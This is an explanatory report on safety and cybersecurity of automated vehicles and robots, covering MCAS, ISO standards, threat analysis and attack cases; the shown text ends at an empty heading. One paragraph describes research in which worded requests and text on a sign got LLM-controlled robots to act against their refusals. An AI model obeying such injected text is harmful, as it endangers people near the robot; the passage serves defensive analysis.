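Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when an assumed human response determines how much protection a machine gets. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor's reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

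According to the NTSB's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counteract it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", a category for effects such as a heavier crew workload. The usual aviation standard allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion, and it requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

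According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing assessed how pilots would react and did not rate the hazard highly enough to require a second sensor. The tanker that Boeing built for the US Air Force had a milder MCAS with at least two sensors. That version moved the tail once per activation, with limited force, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, Boeing raised the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in 2016. Its pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the classification unchanged.

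Those simulator tests moved the tail but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore experienced a turning trim wheel, a heavy control column and a falling nose, but not the other effects of a bad reading. On the real flights, one faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

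Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in its last six minutes or so of faulty operation. A different crew had cut off power to the tail's motor on the aircraft's previous flight and landed. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The motor appears from the flight data to have had power again shortly before the crash, when MCAS activated once more. The two crashes killed 346 people. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

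CBS News reports that Boeing allowed about four seconds for pilots to respond, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also made an optimistic estimate after the first crash. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying the FAA concluded that 99 of 100 crews could react correctly within ten seconds. C1 assumes the same success rate for drivers.

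Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, the case is more worrying, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly without testing this against every alert a fault would cause. In its later review, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor and the crew's recognition and response as separate safety issues. They are separate design problems, but the sensor fault both created the hazard and made it harder to recognise. An analyst applying the process industry's independence rule would therefore have questioned the credit given to the pilots as a safeguard.

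Reform has been slow. US law now requires manufacturers to use realistic assumptions about response times, but in 2021 the FAA was only starting to review the literature on how fast pilots respond to alerts (FAA, 2021). Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported a target of the end of 2025 for revised guidance. The manufacturers' association GAMA has published methods for predicting crew errors and choosing representative test pilots, listed by its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. The required changes to the MAX itself are more concrete, and the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) schedules them. The FAA says they include a synthetic source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. The crew could then check the faulty sensor's readings and silence the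 warnings it causes.

### Switching off safely, or carrying on

Most car systems respond to a fault by switching off. For example, if an air suspension system detects that it may have chosen the wrong ride height, it can disable itself and warn the driver, who adjusts to the altered handling. Monkhouse calls this "fail passive". It is *fail-safe* only if the car is safe without the function, which for steering assistance means somebody is steering.

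A driver who is reading while the car travels at 120 km/h can't take over in time if the steering fails. A Level 3 or Level 4 car therefore needs a *fail-operational* design, which keeps the essential function working after a fault, usually with duplicate motors, controllers and power supplies. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *fail-degraded* for an intermediate design, in which the car continues with reduced abilities, perhaps just long enough to reach the hard shoulder.

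Duplicating a component protects very well against independent failures, but much less against failures with a shared cause. Suppose each of two steering channels fails once in 100,000 hours, and the car takes 18 seconds to stop after losing one. The chance of losing the other during those 18 seconds is about 5 in 100 million, so the car would lose both about once in a trillion hours. But if just 1% of channel failures have a shared cause, such as water in a connector or the same software bug, the car loses both channels once in ten million hours. That is ten times the failure rate allowed by the ASIL D target. Adding a third identical channel would do little to reduce that rate, but a separate power supply or independently written software might.

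### Hazards without a fault

HARA leaves out cases in which nothing malfunctions, such as a working camera that mistakes the side of a white lorry for bright sky. These come under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448. Analysts look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun and a pale, flat-sided vehicle, that expose a weakness in the design. They judge the resulting risk, change the design or its limits, and test again. Analysts will not think of every dangerous combination, so developers also have to search for others in varied driving and keep watching for them after the car goes on sale.

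ISO 21448 classifies severity, exposure and controllability as ISO 26262 does, but an ASIL would not help here, because a more reliable circuit would run the same inadequate software. The developer instead sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of a particular hazardous behaviour, and must show that the car meets it. Possible fixes include adding a radar, which doesn't depend on light, lowering the top speed, or keeping the feature off when the sun is low.

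Teams analyse foreseeable misuse in the same way. For the lane-centring feature, a team might start with a driver who believes the car is at Level 3 when it is at Level 2. They ask what could produce that belief (two similar icons, or a hands-free mode that works for weeks without trouble), what the driver would then do, and which hazards would become uncontrollable. Monkhouse adds that letting drivers decide when to switch a feature on makes its use unpredictable, which means the team must cover more cases.

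Learned perception makes it hard to show that a system meets the acceptance criterion. Suppose a neural network misses a stationary lorry in 1% of test images. Consecutive frames show the same lorry in the same light, so a network that misses it once may miss it in every frame until impact. The chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames could therefore be far higher than the 1 in 10²⁰ expected if the errors were independent. The 1% is also an average over the test images. The rate might be close to zero for ordinary lorries and close to 100% for a type that was rare in the training data, in which case the rate on the road would depend on how often the car meets that type. Because a network's error rate depends on its surroundings as well as the network itself, engineers can't estimate it from similar networks in the way they estimate a resistor's failure rate from similar parts.

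ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, is meant to fill this gap. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components, and concentrates on machine learning. Its draft had sections on metrics and thresholds, architecture and data. For the lorry detector, a team following these would specify which kinds of lorry and lighting the data must include, report errors for each group as well as on average, and perhaps add a second sensor with different weaknesses. The document doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a "publicly available specification", a form ISO uses to publish guidance quickly, and has been marked for revision since February 2026.

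### Analysing one unsafe command

A hazard can also arise when the car, its perception and the driver each do something reasonable. Analysts can look for these cases with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause them.

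Consider a car that suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to approve it. The hazard is a collision with a vehicle in the next lane. STPA examines each command in four ways:

| How the command could be unsafe | The driver's approval |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The driver ignores the suggestion although the lane is about to end |
| Given when it is dangerous | The driver approves while a motorcycle is in the blind spot |
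| Given too early, too late or out of order | The driver approves six seconds after the suggestion, when the gap has closed |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The driver cancels when the car is halfway across |

Monkhouse recommends using questions from Megan France's extension of STPA about how the person chose the action, what they believed about the system, and how they came to believe it. In the late approval, the driver may have checked the mirror when the suggestion appeared, answered a passenger, and then pressed the button without looking again. The driver assumed the suggestion was current because it was still on the display. They also believed that the car would check for traffic before moving, while its designers had treated the approval as the driver's confirmation that the lane was clear. Nothing has broken, but neither the driver nor the car has checked the lane just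 before the move.

The analysis leads to requirements that the suggestion expire after, say, two seconds, and that the car check the gap again immediately before it moves and refuse if the gap has closed. Security extensions of STPA also consider that an attacker might forge the approval. STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't produce an ASIL, but a HARA that lists only malfunctions of the lane-change controller would probably miss the case where the gap closes before the car moves.

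Monkhouse thinks STPA needs changing for shared driving, because analysts usually put the human at the top of the control diagram, giving orders to the machine. That suits a driver who selects a destination, but not one who holds the wheel while a motor also turns it. Her version divides driving into detailed tasks and records which party performs and monitors each one. She tested it mostly on her own case studies, but also in a workshop with engineers at the automated-driving company Oxbotica. She describes it as a proof of concept.

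### Does controllability still make sense?

Monkhouse objects more broadly that controllability rests on three old assumptions: that the driver is always in charge, that the driver is continuously part of the control loop and so knows what is happening, and that a faulty system can simply switch off. Shared control weakens all three. For example, a lane-keeping system that corrects a distracted driver is most active when the driver is least ready to act as its backup, yet a conventional rating would assume an attentive average driver.

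Safety goals have the same problem. "Acceleration shall not exceed driver demand" is meaningless when the driver makes no demand. Monkhouse suggests goals that someone could check from outside the car, such as a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead. Teams could adopt this modest change now, and the goals would apply whether a person or a computer is driving.

Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work for the automated-lorry developer Torc Robotics, propose two additions for driverless vehicles. "Transferability" describes how reliably the vehicle can switch to its own fallback and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. It has classes from T0, for uninterrupted operation, to T3, for no usable fallback. The proposal compares the class that the designers claim with the class that tests support in a particular place:

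ΔT = T_achievable − T_designed

A lorry's T1 fallback might normally take it to the hard shoulder. On a bridge without a shoulder, the evidence may support only a stop in the lane, which is T2. ΔT is then 1, and the company has to qualify its claim, gather more evidence or keep the lorry off such bridges. "Predictability" is how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate its movements before they have to respond. Sudden braking for a shadow would score badly because a following driver has no reason to expect it.

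The paper overstates the gap in ISO 26262 that predictability is meant to fill. It quotes the standard as defining controllability by the driver's reactions, but the 2018 edition refers to everyone involved, including people near the vehicle. A cyclist's chance of swerving out of the way therefore already counts towards controllability, although analysts often neglect it.

A more serious problem would arise if transferability became part of the ASIL rating, as the paper suggests it could. ISO 26262 requires analysts to rate a function as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms must be. Counting the vehicle's fallback in the rating would therefore lower the standard the fallback has to meet. It would be safer to keep driverless hazards at C3 unless people outside the vehicle can reliably avoid the harm, and to use ΔT later, in the safety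 case, to check whether the finished fallback works as well on the bridge as on the open motorway.

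## Analysing cyberattacks on the division of control

The hazard ratings in ISO 26262 assume that components fail by accident, usually one at a time. An attacker can pick the moment, disable several components at once and repeat the attack on every car of the same model.

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely attacked a Jeep Cherokee that the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving at 70 mph (113 km/h) near St Louis. From a laptop miles away, they got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and switched on the air conditioning, radio and wipers, then cut the accelerator on a stretch with no hard shoulder. Greenberg had agreed to the test and expected an attack, but he could not get the car back up to speed. In a car park, the pair also disabled the brakes, and the Jeep rolled into a ditch. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles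 and sent owners a software update on a USB stick, and the mobile network operator blocked the route the researchers had used.

The controllability and exposure ratings for an accidental loss of acceleration in that car would not hold for an attack. For the accidental fault, C1 would be defensible because most drivers could coast to the side of the road, and exposure would be low because stretches without a hard shoulder make up a small share of driving. An attacker, however, can wait until the car reaches such a stretch and then distract the driver as well.

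The effect of an attack also depends on how many cars the attacker can reach. If a random fault causes a false takeover request once in a million hours of use, 10,000 cars in use will produce one every 100 hours on average. An attacker who can reach all 10,000 could trigger the requests together. If 15% of drivers take longer than ten seconds to respond, as in the earlier estimate for requests with no obvious urgency, 1,500 cars would begin to stop at about the same time. A controllability rating for one stopped car may not apply then, because it assumes that the surrounding traffic is behaving normally.

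Attacks also get easier with time. An attack that took experts a year to develop may take a novice an afternoon once the tools are public, whereas a resistor's failure rate doesn't depend on what has been published about it.

### Rating a forged takeover request

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, sets out a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that the standard was released in August 2021 after five years of work, and that it describes the steps at a high level and leaves the use cases to the reader.

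For example, a Level 3 car might be travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while the driver watches a film. A controller in the car, here called the takeover module, receives messages such as "camera fault" from other controllers and "road ahead closed" from the manufacturer's servers. When it receives one, it alerts the driver and starts a ten-second countdown to a stop. An attacker wants to trigger this response when nothing is wrong.

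The team first identifies the assets, the things worth protecting. Here the asset is the message that triggers a takeover, and the team needs to protect its integrity because the module must be able to rely on the message being genuine. The team then writes damage scenarios, which describe the harm to road users. A startled driver might swerve into a car in the next lane. If the driver doesn't respond, the car might stop in a live lane, where a lorry could hit it.

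A threat scenario describes how the asset's property could be compromised, for example by somebody sending a false "road ahead closed" message. Teams often look for threats with the STRIDE checklist, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Blocking a genuine request needs a separate analysis from forging one, because blocking is denial of service and forging is spoofing.

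According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the team rates each damage scenario for safety, financial, operational and privacy impact, on four levels from negligible to severe. Both crashes could be fatal, so their safety impact is severe. It would be a mistake to lower this rating on the grounds that most drivers would cope, because that would bring the doubtful controllability forecast back into the analysis.

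The team next identifies attack paths, the sequences of actions that could carry out the threat. As *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains, analysts can work down from the threat, asking who could send this message, or up from a known weakness, asking what somebody could do with an unprotected diagnostic port. The team scores each path on five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. The table uses the standard's example point scale with plausible scores for three paths.

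| Factor | Device plugged into the car | Break-in over the mobile connection | Stolen staff login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 1 (a week) | 17 (six months) | 4 (a month) |
| Expertise | 3 (proficient) | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the system | 3 (restricted) | 7 (confidential) | 7 (confidential) |
| Window of opportunity | 10 (difficult) | 0 (unlimited) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) |
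| Total | 17 | 34 | 15 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low | Medium |

Totals up to 13 count as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and higher totals as very low. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), a threat takes the rating of its most feasible path, which here is medium. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2 at very low feasibility, 3 at low, 4 at medium and 5 at high. The forged request therefore has a risk value of 4 out of 5.

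An attack path usually has several steps, so teams need a rule for combining their scores. The tool in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores each step separately and gives the path the score of its hardest step. This ignores the extra effort of completing several hard steps, so it tends to overstate the attack's feasibility, which is safer than understating it.

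These numbers can change without any change to the car. If someone publishes a working tool for the mobile break-in, a proficient attacker might need only a day and a laptop. The total would then fall from 34 to 3, raising feasibility from very low to high and the threat's risk value to 5.

The choice of rating method matters as much. The standard also permits a simpler method that considers only where the attacker has to be, and rates network attacks as the most feasible and physical attacks as the least. Under this method, the mobile break-in is rated high from the start and the plugged-in device very low, the reverse of their order in the table. The simpler method suits an early design, when nobody knows how hard the break-in will be. For a finished car, a team could use both methods and investigate where the ratings differ.

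The risk value also does not show how many vehicles an attack could affect. The plugged-in device and the stolen login both score 4, but the device affects one car and the login could affect the fleet. A team should therefore record this number for each attack path.

### Deriving the defences

The team can then avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. Avoiding it might mean that the servers can never trigger a takeover, although the cars would then hear about closed roads later. To reduce it, the manufacturer could combine several measures:

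- Each message carries a cryptographic code and a counter, so the module rejects forgeries and replayed messages. This defeats a simple plugged-in device.
- A gateway stops the entertainment system from sending messages to the driving controllers.
- The module checks the stated reason against other evidence, such as the camera's own diagnostics or traffic speeds ahead.
- Two employees must approve any message to more than a few cars, and the servers send it in small batches.
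- The manufacturer watches the rate of requests. A fleet that normally issues 100,000 a year averages about 11 an hour, so 200 in a minute should stop the next batch.

Cryptographic codes don't help against the stolen login, because the company's own servers would correctly sign the attacker's message. The evidence check and the second approver make this attack harder and might raise the path's total from 15 to 21, which would make its feasibility low and its risk value 3.

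The manufacturer might accept the remaining risk because it assumes that the second employee examines each message. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that the company must then record its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can monitor. This claim should be scrutinised because it depends on a person supervising a process that is almost always right. An employee who has approved 500 genuine closures may approve the forged one without reading it.

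Engineers can also reduce the impact of an attack. For example, when the car can't confirm that a request is urgent, it could slow down, stay in its lane and head for the next lay-by. This may be the wrong response to a real fault, and joint safety and security methods have to settle such conflicts.

### What the attacker disturbs

A TARA sorts threats by asset, which suits engineers protecting each component. Sorting attacks by the part of the human–machine relationship they disturb is more useful for judging whether a person can still act as a backup.

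| What is disturbed | In a car | In a robot | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine senses | A false satellite position places the car on an approved road | False calibration data makes the arm misjudge its position | Notice the mismatch, if watching |
| What the person is shown | The display says the car is steering after it has stopped doing so | The control unit says the motors are off | Very little, unless another cue contradicts the display |
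| Who holds authority | The car ignores the brake pedal | Software switches the arm from manual to automatic | Use a control that doesn't pass through the software |
| Whether the person can be reached | A blocked takeover request | A jammed wireless stop button | Nothing in time, so the machine must become safe by itself |

Human supervision is most valuable against false sensing, because the attack does not affect the driver's own view of the road. When the display is false, a conscientious person may make matters worse by following it. It would therefore be wrong to credit "the operator" with the same reduction in risk in all four rows. An attacker can also combine attacks from different rows, for instance by moving a robot while the display shows that it is off.

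In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues examined a caged ABB robot arm with a widely used controller and a handheld control unit called a teach pendant. Software flaws let them take over the controller across a network. They then made the pendant show "motors off" and manual mode while the robot was in automatic mode with its motors on. An operator who believed the screen might have walked up to a machine that could start moving at any moment.

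In another test, researchers altered the robot arm's control settings, and it strayed from a straight line by less than 2 mm. An observer would probably not notice the error, but it could ruin a part or weaken a weld.

The arm had some protection that the attackers' software could not rewrite. A separate safety board, built mostly from fixed circuits and relays, could block the robot, and a physical key selected manual or automatic mode. On YuMi, an ABB robot that works beside people without a cage, the mode switch was in software. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but its code suggested that an attacker could change the mode without the operator. If so, YuMi had weaker protection against software attacks than the arm, although it needed stronger protection because it had no cage.

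ABB fixed most of the flaws, but the researchers said that some were hard to remove without disrupting how the controller starts up. ABB also regarded the weak password protection as intended, because the login system was mainly meant to prevent staff mistakes. Such a system is a reasonable safety measure, but it doesn't keep out attackers. Factories may also delay updates because stopping production is expensive, which gives attackers longer to use a known flaw.

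### Legged and humanoid robots

Some mobile robots used in laboratories and public places have similar flaws. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a weakness in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of a robot, which could then automatically infect others nearby. A safety case that treats two such robots as independent would therefore fail.

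INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. These scores measure the effect on data and computing, not the harm a 35 kg humanoid could do to somebody next to it, so a robot's owner still has to assess the physical danger.

Researchers found further flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid in 2026. According to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, by early August the company had fixed a cloud service that released a robot's encryption key without checking who owned the robot. The researchers also found Bluetooth flaws in the robot's built-in software, which were harder to fix. Until these are fixed, owners can switch off wireless functions where possible and keep people out of the robot's reach.

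An attacker may not need to break into a robot that takes instructions through a language model. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported that carefully worded requests could get three such systems, including a Unitree robot dog, to plan or carry out actions they were supposed to refuse. Words on a sign in the camera's view can also influence some models. The underlying problem is that the model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from anyone else's text. Training the model to refuse more requests helps, but dependable protection requires a separate controller that limits the robot's speed, force and location and takes no instructions from the model.

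### People as a way in

Attackers often find it easier to deceive a person than to break encryption. A technician may give a password to a caller who claims to be from the manufacturer, or plug in an infected USB stick. The threat list in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) includes staff who abuse their access, owners and maintenance engineers whom attackers trick into helping, and people who don't follow security procedures.

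Quarta and colleagues also sent a survey to 50 robotics specialists and received 20 replies. Of those who answered, 28% didn't restrict access to the robot's controller, 30% had robots accessible from the internet, and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. More than half thought a cyberattack was unrealistic. The sample is too small to describe the industry, but people who think an attack is unrealistic are unlikely to suspect one when a robot behaves oddly.

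### Do people notice an attack?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025). Fifty people drove a medium-duty truck on a real road, and Lanigan attacked its instrument display at the same place on each drive. One group had no warning, another knew an attack was possible, and a third also had simple instructions for responding.

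| Group | Average reaction time |
|---|---|
| No warning | 30.3 s |
| Warning | 16.1 s |
| Warning and instructions | 7.5 s |

Without a warning, 83% of professional drivers stopped, but only 9% of ordinary drivers did. All drivers who were given instructions stopped. The journal version, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, concludes that drivers need a clear procedure as well as awareness of the threat.

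The improvement is large, but each group had only about 17 people, including six or seven professionals. Even if all 17 stop, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 84%. The participants had also heard about the attack just before driving, whereas an owner might have read a leaflet three years earlier. The average prepared driver took 7.5 seconds to react, and a car at 120 km/h travels 250 metres in that time, so instructions can limit a slow attack but not one that steers the car out of its lane.

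Drivers in automated cars may have less reason to suspect that something is wrong. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, put 38 people in a simulated Level 3 car and gave them a word search. A ransom message appeared on the central screen during one overtaking manoeuvre, and the turn signals silently failed during another. The car never issued a takeover request, but nine of 33 drivers took over after the ransom message and six of 32 after the silent failure. The abstract presents these rates as different, but the difference was not statistically significant.

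The ransom message had no effect on the automation, so the safest response was probably to let the car keep driving. One participant took over and crashed about four seconds after the message appeared. An attacker could thus cause a crash through the driver without tampering with the steering or brakes. Advising drivers to stop whenever a screen warns of an attack could also let an attacker stop them with a forged warning. Instructions should depend on what the car is actually doing, and in fast traffic they should direct drivers to a safe place before they stop.

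Training may improve what drivers look at. In the simulator experiment *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, trained drivers looked at information relevant to the attack more often than drivers given placebo training. But the drivers who crashed while watching an obstacle show that looking in the right place is only part of a response.

Passengers are in an even weaker position. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people simulated robotaxi rides. On a five-point scale, their average sense of safety fell from 3.78 on a normal ride to 2.64 when the car changed route without explanation and 2.29 when ransomware locked the tablet. Participants reported these feelings afterwards, so the results don't show that passengers would identify an attack or report it promptly. The team wants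 threat analyses to rate such effects alongside safety and privacy. This is reasonable for a taxi company worried about losing customers, but ratings for fear and injury should not offset each other in a single score.

People who detect an attack may respond by switching off a safeguard. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) tested airline pilots in a flight simulator with attacks on their instruments. The pilots knew the study concerned cyberattacks, but not when an attack would come or what form it would take. In more than a third of cases, they switched off the safety system under attack. This was often sensible, because the system was giving false alarms, but it also removed their protection against a real collision. Designers therefore need to decide in advance what will replace a safety system that its users no longer trust.

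### UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156

For road vehicles, much of this analysis is now legally required. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle is off the road. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each type, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate defences in place and test them. The approval authority checks the documents and has some of the defences tested on a vehicle, focusing on the high risks.

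After sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks, record data that investigators can use, and report to the authority at least once a year on whether its defences still work. These duties should lead the manufacturer to correct a rating, such as the 34 points for the mobile break-in, when a tool for the attack appears. A year is far too long to wait in that case. The regulation also requires more frequent reports where relevant and a fix "within a reasonable timeframe", but it doesn't set a number of days.

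The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK approval authority, says that the requirements map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434. The requirements have applied in the EU to new types of mass-produced cars and goods vehicles since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they must pass the requirements on to suppliers through contracts.

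An authority can easily check that a manufacturer has considered every threat on the UN list, but it is much harder to check whether the manufacturer has judged drivers' reactions realistically. The list sorts threats mainly by technical route, such as servers, communication channels and updates, so a manufacturer could address every entry and still assume that a driver will notice when a display is false.

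UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates, which are the quickest way to fix a flaw but could also give an attacker access to every car at once. Manufacturers need a certified update management system. They must protect updates from tampering, track which software version each vehicle has, and assess whether an update affects safety or anything the authority approved. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation.

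The manufacturer must also tell users what an update is for and what it changes. This is enough for a new map. But an update that removes the need to hold the wheel, or shortens the time before an alert, changes what the driver has to do, and many owners will dismiss the message. For such an update, the manufacturer could keep the changed feature off until the driver has tried the new alert with the car parked.

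## Resolving conflicts between safety and security requirements

A factory uses driverless carts to move parts between its buildings. The safety engineer wants a red stop button on every cart that anyone can press, while the security engineer wants the carts to accept commands only from people they can identify. No cart can fully meet both requirements, although both are meant to protect the people in the yard.

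Many safety and security requirements do not conflict. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier classification of how they interact. Some requirements are independent. For example, encrypting stored video has no effect on the brakes. Others reinforce each other, such as when a cryptographic code on each message exposes both accidental corruption and forgery. Sometimes one requirement depends on the other. A software speed limit, for instance, protects people only as long as nobody can tamper with it. Only the category "antagonism" covers requirements that obstruct each other.

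PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a set of training slides for process engineers, defines a conflict as a system missing its target performance because its safety and security measures "are not coordinated". On this definition, the measures conflict rather than the aims, so engineers can often resolve the conflict by choosing different measures.

### Four common conflicts

An emergency stop works because the person nearest the danger can use it without permission. If that person has to spend ten seconds entering a code, an automated cart moving at 2 metres per second travels another 20 metres. But if the cart accepts any radio stop command, someone outside the site can halt it with a cheap transmitter. A code of practice from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) describes a similar conflict over encryption, which protects a command link but adds delay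 and another function that can fail.

A cart that stops when its sensors disagree protects people from faults, but an attacker can force it to stop by jamming its radio or shining a light at its scanner. Similarly, if a fire alarm unlocks a building's doors, an intruder can set it off to get in. If false stops are frequent, staff may disable the cart's stopping function. BSI's *Safety of machinery* mentions that an attack on a machine's availability can lead to a safety function being bypassed.

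Safety and security requirements conflict over software updates. According to PERA, engineers can validate and freeze a safety design, but security may deteriorate unless they patch it. Suppose a tool for attacking the carts appears three days after researchers disclose a flaw, and retesting the patched software takes six weeks. The factory can run vulnerable carts for 39 days or install a patch that might have changed how they brake. It can avoid both by switching off the remote link or lowering the speed until testing ends. Putting the braking software on a separate controller also shortens the wait if engineers can show that the patch doesn't affect it.

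The fourth conflict is that a human override lets a person correct faulty software but also helps anyone who has seized the controls. IET illustrates this with cockpit doors. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted doors that resist force and let the crew inside overrule the access code. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot used this protection to lock out his captain and crashed an Airbus A320. New rules then required two people on the flight deck, although some earlier pilots had deliberately crashed with a second person present. Letting ground staff open the door or fly the aircraft remotely would have given attackers another way in.

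### Ways to coordinate the analyses

A company can keep separate safety and security teams and have them exchange results at agreed points. The safety team lists the hazards and the commands that could cause them. The security team works out how an attacker could trigger or block those commands and proposes defences, which the safety team checks for delays and new failures. PERA sets out such a sequence for process plants: a hazard analysis, a first security assessment, the division of the network into zones, a detailed security assessment, and a merged list of requirements. If the teams can't reconcile the requirements, they go back to the project's scope.

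A company can also extend a method that one team already knows, usually by adding attacks to a safety analysis, or have both teams work on one shared model of the system. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) argues that hazards in such a model help security engineers set priorities, and that software can detect some conflicts between protective measures automatically. But the software can only detect conflicts that the model represents, so a model without timing would not reveal that a stop command arrives too late.

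The table compares four joint methods.

| Method | Takes in | Produces | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAHARA | Functions or components, and threats to them | A security level for each threat; a list of threats for the hazard analysis | Attacks that combine several steps |
| FMVEA | Components and their connections | Risk ratings for each component's failures and threats | Interactions between components |
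| Attack–fault tree | One harmful event, with the faults and attack steps that might lead to it | Combinations that cause the event, with costs or probabilities if data exist | Events that nobody chose to analyse |
| STPA-Sec | Unacceptable losses and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe commands and their causes, including attacks | Data leaks and other attacks that leave control unaffected |

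Georg Macher and colleagues introduced SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment) in 2015. Analysts identify threats with STRIDE, then score each one by the resources and knowledge an attacker needs and the severity of the result. They pass threats that could endanger people to the ordinary hazard analysis. For the carts, a forged restart would go to the safety team, while theft of delivery records would stay with the security team. SAHARA fits easily into a carmaker's existing process, but the safety team may then rate controllability as if the fault were accidental.

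In failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), the analyst examines the system one component at a time. For example, the cart's radio can lose its connection (a failure mode) or an attacker can jam it (a threat mode), and the analyst rates both. The method requires little more than a parts list. Torkildson and colleagues found that analysts can complete the safety and security analyses separately, so they may overlook how safety and security affect each other.

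An attack–fault tree breaks a harmful event into smaller ones. Its end points are component failures or attack steps, as *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) explains. Suppose the event is "a cart hits someone after the supervisor has ordered it to stop". This happens only if the order fails to arrive and the cart's scanner misses the person. Either could result from a fault or an attack. An attacker might jam the radio for €200 and hope for a scanner fault, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. For €5,000, the attacker could also blind the scanner and succeed half the time.

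One attack is cheaper and the other is more likely to work, so neither is best on every measure. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) therefore calculates the set of attacks that no other attack beats on every measure, and warns against merging safety and security into a single metric. The tree still needs believable numbers, and nobody has good ones for attackers. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that found no model that precisely represents how safety and security interact. The models the survey examined mostly combine parts of older safety and security methods.

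STPA-Sec extends STPA, the analysis of unsafe commands, to include attacks as causes, such as tampering with feedback or deliberately congesting a communication link. In the boat study, Torkildson and colleagues used it to find that a speed command from shore could arrive too late if somebody jammed the wireless link. But analysts might miss poorly encrypted stored data because it doesn't affect any control command. Another limitation, according to *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019), is that the security analysis comes only after the safety analysis, as part of the search for causes.

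### What the standards require

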